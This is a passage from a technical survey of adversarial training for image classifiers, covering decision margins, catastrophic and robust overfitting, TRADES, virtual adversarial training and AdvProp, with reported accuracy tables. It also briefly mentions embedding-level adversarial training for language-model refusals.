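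A margin can also correlate strongly with accuracy because both depend on the settings. The competition's score, from 0 to 100, measures how much information a quantity adds about the generalization gap once the settings are known. For the SVHN networks, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.68 for the input margin and 0.70 for the first hidden layer's margin, but their competition scores were 6 and 37. Most of the input margin's correlation therefore probably came from the settings.

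Adversarial training was not one of the settings in this benchmark, so even a strong correlation among these networks wouldn't show what happens when a defender deliberately moves the boundary away from the images.

### How margins change during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked the margin while training convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. After every epoch, or pass through the training set, they ran DeepFool on 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

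The average margin was very small before training and jumped during the first epoch. It then fell, quickly at first and then more slowly, even when the error rates were already low. The margins of training and test images were about the same. Misclassified images were closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and they too moved closer during training.

In ordinary training, test accuracy rises while the average input margin shrinks. For linear classifiers on separable data, by contrast, theory predicts that gradient descent gradually approaches the largest possible margin. That theory concerns the example nearest the boundary, whereas Mickisch and colleagues averaged over all the images.

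With adversarial training, the margin shrank much less and stayed relatively large. The change in training method caused this difference. Mickisch and colleagues use the result to reject one explanation for the decline, that the networks were too small to combine wide margins with high accuracy. But the result rules this out only if the adversarially trained networks were as accurate as the others. The researchers also reject overfitting as an explanation, because the margin was already shrinking while the test error was still falling.

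DeepFool gives only an upper bound on each of these margins. The amount by which it overstates them may change during training, which could distort the size of the measured decline.

### Curvature

Two networks can have the same logit margin and the same gradient at an image but different input margins. Suppose that the lead of the correct class falls along the path to the boundary as

$$1.6 - 5s - \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa s^2$$

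where $s$ is the distance travelled and κ is the curvature. With κ = 0, the lead reaches zero at $s = 0.32$. With κ = 50, the slope steepens along the way and the lead reaches zero at $s = 0.17$. The first-order estimate is 0.32 in both cases, so it overstates the second margin by almost a factor of two.

A network can therefore widen its input margins by becoming flatter around the images, without raising its logit margins. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and three other researchers reported that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around images. They also found that penalizing curvature, without training on adversarial examples, made networks more robust. The second result is stronger evidence that flatness itself helps, because adversarial training also changes many other things.

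Fawzi and others, cited by Mickisch and colleagues, found that the decision boundary near natural images is flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few.

Curvature also affects comparisons between networks, because methods based on linear approximation should be more accurate on flatter networks. This may be why DeepFool, compared with SuperDeepFool, understated how much adversarial training widened ResNet-50's margin. However, DeepFool is not always accurate on robust networks, and it greatly overstated the margin of one trained on MNIST.

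### Training for a wider margin

Elsayed and colleagues built the first-order estimate into a loss function that penalizes training images whose estimated distance to the boundary is too small, at the input and at hidden layers. According to Mouton and colleagues, this measurably widened the margins but brought no significant gain in test accuracy, although the correlations at hidden layers might have suggested one. Jiang and colleagues used the value of this loss at four layers to predict the generalization gap, and in all three groups of networks it did worse than guessing the average gap.

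Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding and colleagues introduced, uses adversarial examples for the same purpose. Let $m(x, \theta)$ be the logit margin, and let $\delta^*$ be the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the boundary. If the network is smooth there, the effect of the weights on the input margin is

$$\nabla_\theta\,(\text{input margin}) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(x + \delta^*,\, \theta)}{\|\nabla_x\, m(x + \delta^*,\, \theta)\|_2}$$

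If a change in the weights raises the lead of the correct class at the nearest boundary point, the boundary moves away from the image by the rise in the lead divided by the slope. For $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.2)$, the nearest boundary point is $(0.608, 0.456)$ and the slope is 5, so the margin's gradient with respect to the two weights is about $(0.122, 0.091)$. Raising the first weight from 3 to 3.1 should widen the margin by about 0.012, which an exact calculation confirms.

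MMA training attacks each image with a perturbation just large enough to change the network's prediction, whereas standard adversarial training uses the same ε for every image. The perturbation is small for an image close to the boundary and grows as the image's margin widens. Images that the network already misclassifies have no margin, so the method trains on them unaltered.

Other methods increase the logit margin. Khazem adds two terms to the cross-entropy loss. The first, $\max(0, 1 - m)^2$, penalizes logit margins $m$ below 1. The second penalizes differences between the network's predictions for an image and for a noisy, blurred copy of it. With a ResNet-50, the method raised test accuracy from 87.6% to 91.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.4% to 69.2% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on images with common corruptions rose from 39.9% to 43.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100.

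These gains don't show that a larger logit margin improves generalization, because the networks also trained on noisy and blurred copies of the training images, a form of data augmentation. Khazem compared noise alone, blur alone and both together, but all three versions included the margin term. No attacker chose the corruptions, so the results on them aren't evidence about adversarial robustness either.

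### Can a margin be too wide?

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2022 that adversarial training makes the margin needlessly large in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy. A classifier with one input feature shows how this could happen. Suppose the true boundary between classes A and B is at 0.3, and the training set contains one example of A at 0 and one of B at 1. With ε = 0.2, any boundary between 0.2 and 0.8 protects both examples. Adversarial training with the logistic loss still places the boundary at 0.5, because that balances the losses of the two examples. Compared with the true boundary, this increases the margin of the A example from 0.3 to 0.5, which adds no protection against perturbations of up to ε, and the classifier mislabels every new input between 0.3 and 0.5.

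Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training, adds examples with deliberately wrong labels to keep the margin from growing too far. They reported higher clean accuracy without losing robustness. If so, at least part of the extra margin was unnecessary.

In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They identified the correctly classified training images that an attack could make the network misclassify with a tenth of this budget. Reducing the training perturbations for these images to a tenth, or to zero, had almost no effect on the network's robustness, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations for all the other images made the network much less robust.

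Researchers had disagreed about how to treat images near the boundary. Wang and colleagues list two methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, that give these images more weight in training, while others, including MMA and helper-based training, reduce their weights or perturbations. The new experiment supports the second approach, at least for this network and dataset. Wang and colleagues conclude that fully perturbing these images complicates the boundary without teaching the network anything that generalizes. Alternatively, the network may remain vulnerable on most of these images even when it trains on them at full strength, so weaker perturbations lose little robustness.

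The experiment doesn't directly test Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's claim, because it changes the perturbation for certain images, whereas their claim concerns certain directions. But both results suggest that some of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training brings no gain in robustness. Wang and colleagues built a full training method on this finding and report that it balances clean and robust accuracy better than 14 related methods. The method also includes a new penalty on inconsistent predictions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the weaker perturbations.

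## Training experiments on robustness

How well adversarial training protects new images depends mainly on how close the attack comes to the worst possible perturbation and on how much training data the network has.

### The training loop and its cost

With PGD as the attack, each iteration has five steps:

1. Take a batch of labeled images and give each one a random perturbation within the budget.
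2. Run the network forward and backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, leaving the weights unchanged.
3. Move every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign, then clip the perturbation to the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken $N$ steps.
5. Run the perturbed images forward and backward once more, this time to get the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

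The last step treats the perturbation as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. At a maximum, a small shift in the perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss, so the gradient at the attacked image is the gradient of the worst-case loss. For the linear classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$ at $(0.8, 0.2)$ with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the worst-case score is $w \cdot x - 0.1\|w\|_1$. Its gradient with respect to the weights is $(0.7, 0.3)$, which is the attacked input. Mądry and colleagues point out that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for deep networks, because their units are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The adversarial loss still fell steadily during training in their experiments.

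An ordinary iteration needs one forward and backward pass, while this loop needs $N + 1$. An iteration with a ten-step attack therefore takes about 11 times as much computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, timed training on CIFAR-10 with a single graphics card. An epoch took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, 25 seconds with FGSM, and 13 seconds with "free" adversarial training, which takes about as long per epoch as ordinary training.

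Free training uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the weights, and it repeats the same batch several times so that the perturbation can grow. Each epoch is faster than in PGD training, but free training needed 80 epochs to reach a robust accuracy of 45%, while PGD training needed only 10. Both took about 17 minutes, compared with six minutes for FGSM training.

### The first results with PGD

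Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with ε = 0.3 and 40 attack steps of 0.01, and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255. The table shows both networks' accuracy on test images under several attacks.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
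| Strongest PGD attack tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with a Carlini-Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest transfer attack from a second robust copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Without adversarial training, the MNIST network was 99.2% accurate on clean images but only 6.4% accurate under FGSM.

The strongest attack on the MNIST network took 100 steps and kept the best of 20 random starts. The shorter attack took 40 steps of 0.01, for a total of 0.4, which isn't enough to cross the permitted range of 0.6. That may be one reason more steps and more starts lowered the accuracy by almost four points.

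Mądry and colleagues also examined whether PGD comes close to the true worst case. They attacked each of five images per dataset from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended almost as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget, but their losses were nearly equal and none was exceptionally high. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. The experiment doesn't rule out a high maximum in a small region that gradient steps rarely reach.

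When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest MNIST networks on adversarial examples generated with PGD, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

### Label leaking

FGSM takes much less computation than PGD, but training on it can produce a network that resists only FGSM. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found an early sign of this on ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). They replaced half of the images in every training batch with one-step adversarial examples. The network trained with FGSM correctly classified 76.6% of clean test images and 88.7% of images attacked by FGSM with ε = 8/255, so the attack had made the images easier for it to classify.

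Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about the label. Against the linear classifier above, FGSM always lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ for class A inputs, and does the opposite for class B. A network flexible enough to recognize these two patterns could predict the label from the perturbation alone.

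Label leaking disappeared when the researchers used an attack that doesn't use the correct label. This attack takes one step towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. A network trained on it was 77.3% accurate on clean images and 73.4% under the same attack at 8/255.

That result didn't show that the network was robust. When Kurakin and colleagues ran the least-likely-class attack for several steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a network trained on the one-step version was 3.0% accurate, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network. Training on multi-step examples did not improve robustness, and they suspected that much larger networks might be necessary. The following year, Mądry and colleagues used multi-step examples to train robust networks, though on much smaller images.

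### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training often works at first and then fails abruptly, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, recorded it in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

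An artificial example shows how both changes can happen at once. Let $t$ be the fraction of the budget that an attacker uses along the FGSM direction, and suppose that the lead of the correct class is

$$1 - 6t + 7t^2$$

At $t = 0$ the lead is 1 and falling, so the FGSM direction is initially harmful. But FGSM always steps to $t = 1$, where the lead is 2. The network misclassifies the points between about $t = 0.23$ and $t = 0.63$, and an attack with smaller steps finds this region. FGSM also stepped over such a region on the earlier curved classifier. During training, the network can lower its loss on FGSM examples by becoming curved like this, because the training attack never tests the points in between.

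Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this curvature with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradient at an image $x$ and at a random point $x + \eta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\eta}\left[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\right]$$

If the loss is linear throughout the perturbation budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. In the ResNet-18, the alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and the accuracy under PGD fell at the same time. After that, the gradient at an image was almost no use for predicting the gradient at nearby points.

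The researchers reproduced the collapse in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters, where they could inspect the weights. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small pixel-level noise. Its outputs were mostly negative, so most of the units it fed were off, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on and changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter's weights to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. The researchers found no such filter in deep networks, so this mechanism may not explain every case.

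### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues found that networks trained with FGSM can withstand PGD if each training perturbation starts at a random point within the allowed range. They tested the trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using 50 steps of PGD and ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
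| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong and colleagues concluded that their FGSM method is as effective as PGD training. Their best FGSM result matches the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD training with the same faster schedule was 4.6 points better. The evidence from MNIST is stronger because Wong and colleagues could use exact verification, which doesn't depend on an attack. At ε = 0.1, they proved that 96.8% of test images were safe for a network trained with FGSM and 96.7% for one trained with PGD.

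Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. FGSM from the original image changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by pushing every PGD perturbation to the full ε at each pixel before training. The resulting network was 50.6% accurate under attack, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

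Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. If the start is uniform within the budget and the step size is α, the root-mean-square change per pixel after clipping is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the perturbation size is about 7/255. FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate for smaller perturbations because curvature affects them less. With α = 16/255, every pixel ends up at the edge of the budget wherever it starts, so the size is the full 8/255. Random-start training with this step size collapsed in the experiments of Wong and colleagues. Andriushchenko and Flammarion dropped the random start and shortened the FGSM step to 7/255. With early stopping, this gave a robust accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start.

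Random starts raise the perturbation budget at which FGSM training fails, but they don't prevent the failure. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments on CIFAR-10, ordinary FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255 and the random-start version up to 9/255. At 10/255, the random-start version had 0% robust accuracy. Free training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger budgets. Stopping training early recovers some of the lost robust accuracy. At 16/255, random-start FGSM training with early stopping had 22.2% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

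Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of 1 minus the gradient alignment to the loss. It prevented the collapse at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, and brought FGSM training close to ten-step PGD. Training has to differentiate through the gradients in the penalty, so it takes about three times as long as plain FGSM training. By a rough count of passes, it still needs only a little over half as much computation as ten-step PGD.

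A later method, N-FGSM, avoids that extra computation. It adds random noise to the image before the gradient step and doesn't clip the result back into the budget, so its perturbations are larger on average than those of FGSM. Pau de Jorge and colleagues reported in 2022 that it nevertheless prevents catastrophic overfitting, so perturbation size alone can't explain the overfitting.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, connects the start of the collapse to "abnormal" adversarial examples, which the attack creates to mislead the network but which don't mislead it. The point at $t = 1$ in the artificial example is one. Training on such examples distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Lin reports that suppressing them prevents the collapse. Lin also describes the collapsed network as relying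 on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which random-start FGSM rewards although they give no real protection. Perturbing the weights during training disrupts these shortcuts.

### Robust overfitting

Multi-step attacks make a sudden collapse much less likely, but PGD training has a problem that develops more slowly. Leslie Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to it in 2020 and called it robust overfitting. At first, robust accuracy rises on both training and test images. Later, often soon after a cut in the learning rate, robust test accuracy peaks and then declines, while robust training accuracy keeps rising.

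The two kinds of overfitting are different. In catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD falls to zero even on the training images, so the network has overfitted to the attack used in training. In robust overfitting, the network resists a strong attack on the training images but not on new ones. Preventing one doesn't prevent the other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks with GradAlign for up to 200 epochs without catastrophic overfitting, but training for more than 30 epochs slightly reduced robust test accuracy.

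The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. According to Andriushchenko and Flammarion, Rice and colleagues found that well-tuned PGD training outperformed more recently published alternatives. Without early stopping, a new method can therefore look better than PGD training only because the researchers trained the PGD network for too long.

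Another remedy perturbs the weights as well as the images. As Jin and colleagues describe it, this method first finds adversarial examples, then finds a small change $v$ to the weights that raises the loss on them, and finally updates the weights to lower the loss at this worse point:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta + v,\, x + \delta,\, y)\right]$$

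The size of the weight perturbation $v$ is limited. Suppose one set of weights has an adversarial training loss of 0.1, which a small change to the weights can raise to 0.9, and another has a loss of 0.2, which a change of the same size can raise only to 0.3. Ordinary adversarial training would select the first set, while training with weight perturbation would select the second. The hope is that a loss that changes little with the weights will also change little between training and test images.

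Researchers still disagree about why robust overfitting happens. One possible cause is a shortage of data, since Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Other explanations concern the labels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that "hard" labels, which give all the probability to one class, often lead to robust overfitting, and replaces them with softer labels that the network generates itself. An attacked image may be more ambiguous than the original, and a network trained to be certain about it anyway may only be able to do so by memorizing it.

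Lin proposes that ordinary, robust and catastrophic overfitting all occur because networks "over-memorise" particular training patterns. This is compatible with the evidence that robust and catastrophic overfitting need separate remedies, because memorization could take different forms in the two cases. Jin and colleagues give a bound on robust test error that includes correlations between a network's weights. They add a penalty that reduces these correlations and report better robustness in several kinds of network. This improvement doesn't establish that correlated weights cause robust overfitting, since many penalties limit memorization in general.

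These explanations are compatible. With too little data, a network may have to memorize its training examples to fit hard labels under attack, and the memorized solution may be unusually sensitive to changes in the weights.

### TRADES and later variants

Standard adversarial training uses a single loss on attacked images, so it can't set the balance between clean and robust accuracy directly. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates the two. A classifier fails under attack on an input if it mislabels the clean input, or if it labels the clean input correctly but some perturbation changes the label. These cases don't overlap, so

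$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

Neither error has a useful gradient, because labels change in jumps. TRADES replaces the clean error with cross-entropy on the clean image. For the boundary error, it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. If $p(x)$ denotes the network's probabilities for $x$, the loss is

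$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = -\ln p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_k p_k(x) \ln \frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x+\delta)}$$

The weight β sets the price of changing a prediction under attack. Consider two networks that distinguish two classes:

| Probability of the correct class, clean | Under attack | Cross-entropy | Divergence | Loss, β = 1 | Loss, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.46 |
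| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The loss in standard adversarial training depends only on the probability under attack, so it is the same for both networks. The TRADES loss is lower for the network that is more confident on clean images when β = 1, but lower for the one whose predictions change less when β = 6. A large β therefore gives more weight to stability than to clean accuracy, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

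The divergence has its minimum, zero, at δ = 0, so its gradient there is also zero. The attack inside TRADES must therefore start from a randomly perturbed image. The divergence also doesn't depend on the correct label, so it can be computed on unlabeled images.

Many later methods change the loss, the attack or the network itself, and their reported gains depend heavily on the test. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and ε = 8/255, then added modules that adjust the network's internal activations. These included CAS, a 2021 module that suppresses channels that seem to carry patterns an attacker can exploit, and their own module, A3.

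| Network | Clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training alone | 85.0% | 49.1% | 44.3% |
| With CAS | 82.5% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| With A3 | 84.4% | 58.7% | 47.3% |

A3 improved accuracy by 9.5 points under PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack. CAS appeared to raise accuracy slightly under PGD but lower it slightly under AutoAttack. Most of A3's apparent gain, and all of CAS's, came from making PGD less effective.

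### Unlabeled and generated images

If a shortage of data limits robust accuracy, more images should help, even without labels. In the earlier example from the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, one labeled input was enough for accuracy and four were enough for robustness. The classifier built from one input can almost always label three more correctly, so one labeled and three unlabeled inputs are nearly as good as four labeled ones. Yair Carmon and colleagues proved in 2019 that, in this model, this kind of self-training can close the gap between the number of labels needed for ordinary learning and for robust learning.

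Experiments on photographs support the same conclusion. Andriushchenko and Flammarion report that when Croce and Hein re-evaluated published defences, only semi-supervised methods improved on standard PGD training in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, the robust self-training of Raghunathan and colleagues raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points, but their baseline of 45.8% only matched the result Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. Wong and colleagues later reached 50.7% using PGD training with no extra images, a smaller network and a stronger test attack. Better training may therefore account for part of the 12.7-point gain.

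The unlabeled images must resemble the original ones, and the classifier that labels them must usually be right. In 2021, Sven Gowal and colleagues showed that adding generated images can also improve robustness, even when the generator has learned only from the original training set. Jin and colleagues cite later methods, including one by Wang and others, that use diffusion models, which produce images by gradually removing noise.

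A generator can help even when it has been trained on no new photographs. It tends to fill the space between its training images in particular ways, and a classifier that lacks those tendencies can benefit from them. It can also supply so many different images that the classifier rarely trains on the same one twice, which makes them harder to memorize. If the generator produces unrealistic images or assigns them to the wrong class, the classifier learns those errors too.

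### Other budgets and norms

Adversarial training protects against the perturbations used in training, but it may not protect against others. Mądry and colleagues found that their networks did as well or better when ε, the limit on perturbation size, was smaller in testing than in training. When it was larger, the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε passed 0.3. Kurakin and colleagues, who trained with one-step attacks, found that a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that value, so they drew a different ε for each image.

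Changing the norm makes a harder test because it allows perturbations of a different shape. Suppose a CIFAR-10 network withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of up to 8/255. It is then safe against an ℓ2 perturbation of size 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values, which changes each by only 2.3/255. But if the attacker puts the whole perturbation into one value, that value changes by 0.5, about 16 times the limit used in training, and ℓ∞ robustness doesn't guarantee that the network will withstand it. Theory for linear classifiers also shows that training against ℓ∞ attacks can reduce the ℓ2 margin.

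Mądry and colleagues tested their ℓ∞-trained networks with PGD attacks in ℓ2 and reported that the MNIST network was still quite accurate at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. They note that perturbations of that size could confuse a person. This result is only an upper limit on the network's robustness, because a different attack might succeed where PGD fails. Training can cover several norms by including an attack for each, but this takes more computation and may trade robustness in one norm for robustness in another.

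Researchers have also applied min-max training to language models. Text consists of separate tokens, such as words or parts of words, so an attacker can't change it slightly in the direction of a gradient. But a language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the training attack can perturb these numbers within a budget. The outer step then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the desired response, such as refusing a dangerous request. Most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any real text, while replacing a single word can move an embedding much further than the budget allows. Robustness to small changes in the embeddings therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to a reworded prompt.

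## Training experiments on accuracy with unaltered and new data

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD was 87.3% accurate on clean images, while ordinary training reaches about 95%. Drops in accuracy of this size are common, but some researchers have used adversarial examples to make networks more accurate on clean images. These methods differ from robust training mainly in perturbation size and in how they combine perturbed and clean images.

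### Two early results that seem to conflict

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that gave equal weight to clean digits and to FGSM examples with ε = 0.25:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big)$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recomputed the adversarial examples as the network's weights changed during training. Adversarial training lowered the test error from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. With ordinary training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a test error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its error on held-out clean digits levelled off while its error on held-out adversarial digits was still changing, so they used the adversarial error to decide how long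 to train. Five runs on the full training set had an average test error of 0.782%.

Training on FGSM examples reduced the network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection. The error was still 86.2% when the noise moved each pixel up or down by exactly ε, and 90.4% when it moved each pixel by a random amount up to ε. The 17.9% error applies only to FGSM, and later experiments showed that networks trained on FGSM examples can fail completely against PGD.

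*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) reports a difference larger than ten digits with a different network. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget reduced that network's average error on MNIST over repeated runs from 1.11% to 0.79%.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that training on FGSM examples reduced accuracy. They trained four already-trained networks for five more epochs, at half the learning rate, using only perturbed images. The table gives the error on clean test images.

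| Network | Clean images | DeepFool examples | FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

The errors in the first column are the same as those of the original networks, so it is unclear whether five more epochs on clean images would also have helped. This matters most for the 2.6-point gain in the last row.

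Training on DeepFool examples also widened the input margins, as measured with DeepFool, by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for Network in Network. Training on FGSM examples sometimes narrowed them, which measuring with FGSM would have hidden. In a separate run on Network in Network with a lower learning rate, FGSM measurements overstated the benefit of training on FGSM examples and did not show a loss of robustness in the first epoch that DeepFool measurements showed.

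Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attributed the higher clean error to the size of the FGSM perturbations, which they thought produced images unlike any in the test set. To check this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by two and by three before training on the perturbed images. The larger the perturbations, the less robust the network became. A magnified perturbation can turn a 1 into something like a 7, and the network then learns from a wrong label. But the test measured robustness, not clean error, so it supports their explanation only indirectly.

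Perturbation size alone can't explain the conflict with Goodfellow and colleagues' results. In the earlier comparison of the two attacks, the FGSM perturbations were about 0.26 for LeNet on MNIST and 0.11 for the fully connected network. If the training images were perturbed by the same amounts, the fully connected network lost accuracy with perturbations less than half as large as those that had helped the maxout network.

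Two other differences may matter more. Goodfellow and colleagues kept clean digits in the loss, while the other networks trained only on perturbed images during their five extra epochs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reused the same perturbed images in all five epochs, which may have made label leaking more likely, a problem Kurakin and colleagues found with FGSM training. DeepFool's images are much closer to the clean ones, so training only on them changes the networks less. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time on the same networks.

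### Virtual adversarial training

Virtual adversarial training replaces the correct label with the network's own current prediction. For each image, Miyato and colleagues look for the perturbation $r$ whose ℓ2 norm is within a set limit and that changes the predicted probabilities most, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which TRADES later used. They average this largest divergence over all training images, labeled or not, and add the average to the ordinary loss on the labeled images.

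As in TRADES, the gradient of the divergence is zero at the original image, so the first-order method behind FGSM gives no direction. Close to the image, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is its matrix of second derivatives. The most damaging direction is therefore the leading eigenvector of $H$. To find it, the method multiplies a random vector by $H$ and rescales the result, which turns the vector towards the leading eigenvector. The difference between two gradients gives this product without computing $H$.

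For the classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 - 4x_2$, with the other logit fixed at 0, $H = p(1-p)\,ww^\top$. Multiplying by $H$ once therefore turns almost any starting vector into a multiple of $w = (3, -4)$. One multiplication was also enough for the deep networks that Miyato and colleagues trained, and two or four didn't improve accuracy. The whole method takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

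The table compares test errors with those of random perturbation training, which uses the same loss but a random direction.

| Data and number of labels | Ordinary training | Random direction | Virtual adversarial direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 | 1.11% | 0.84% | 0.64% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 6.67% | 6.30% | 5.81% |
| MNIST, 100 | – | 6.81% | 1.36% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | – | 8.41% | 6.83% |
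| CIFAR-10, 4,000 | – | 18.56% | 14.87% |

The adversarial direction gave better results in every row. In the last three rows, the network also trained on the remaining images without their labels. With data augmentation and an extra term that rewards confident predictions, a larger network reached an error rate of 10.55% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, lower than the competing methods of the time.

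When every image had a label, the choice of network mattered more than the method. DenseNet, a deeper architecture, had an error of 3.46% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial perturbations.

### Separate normalization for adversarial images

On ImageNet, adversarial training had usually reduced clean accuracy. Xie, Tan and colleagues saw the same loss in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) when they trained EfficientNet-B3, a convolutional network, only on PGD examples with a budget of 4/255. The network was 78.2% accurate on clean images, compared with 81.7% after ordinary training.

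They suspected batch normalization. This common layer subtracts the mean of each unit's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. During training it computes both from the current batch, and at test time it uses running averages. Suppose a unit's outputs have mean 0 and variance 1 for clean images, and mean 2 and variance 1 for adversarial ones. A batch with equal numbers of both has mean 1 and variance 2. If the network uses these statistics at test time, the normalized outputs for clean images have a mean of −0.71 instead of 0 and a variance of 0.5 instead of 1.

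The AdvProp training method gives adversarial images their own auxiliary normalization layers and shares all other weights between clean and adversarial images. Each clean batch passes through the main normalization layers. An attack on the network with the auxiliary layers then produces an adversarial copy of the batch, which passes through those same layers. Training minimizes the sum of the clean and adversarial losses. The finished network drops the auxiliary layers.

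The experiments with residual networks show the effect of the separate layers most clearly. The table gives accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Adversarial, shared normalization | 73.5% | 76.5% | 77.0% | 77.9% |
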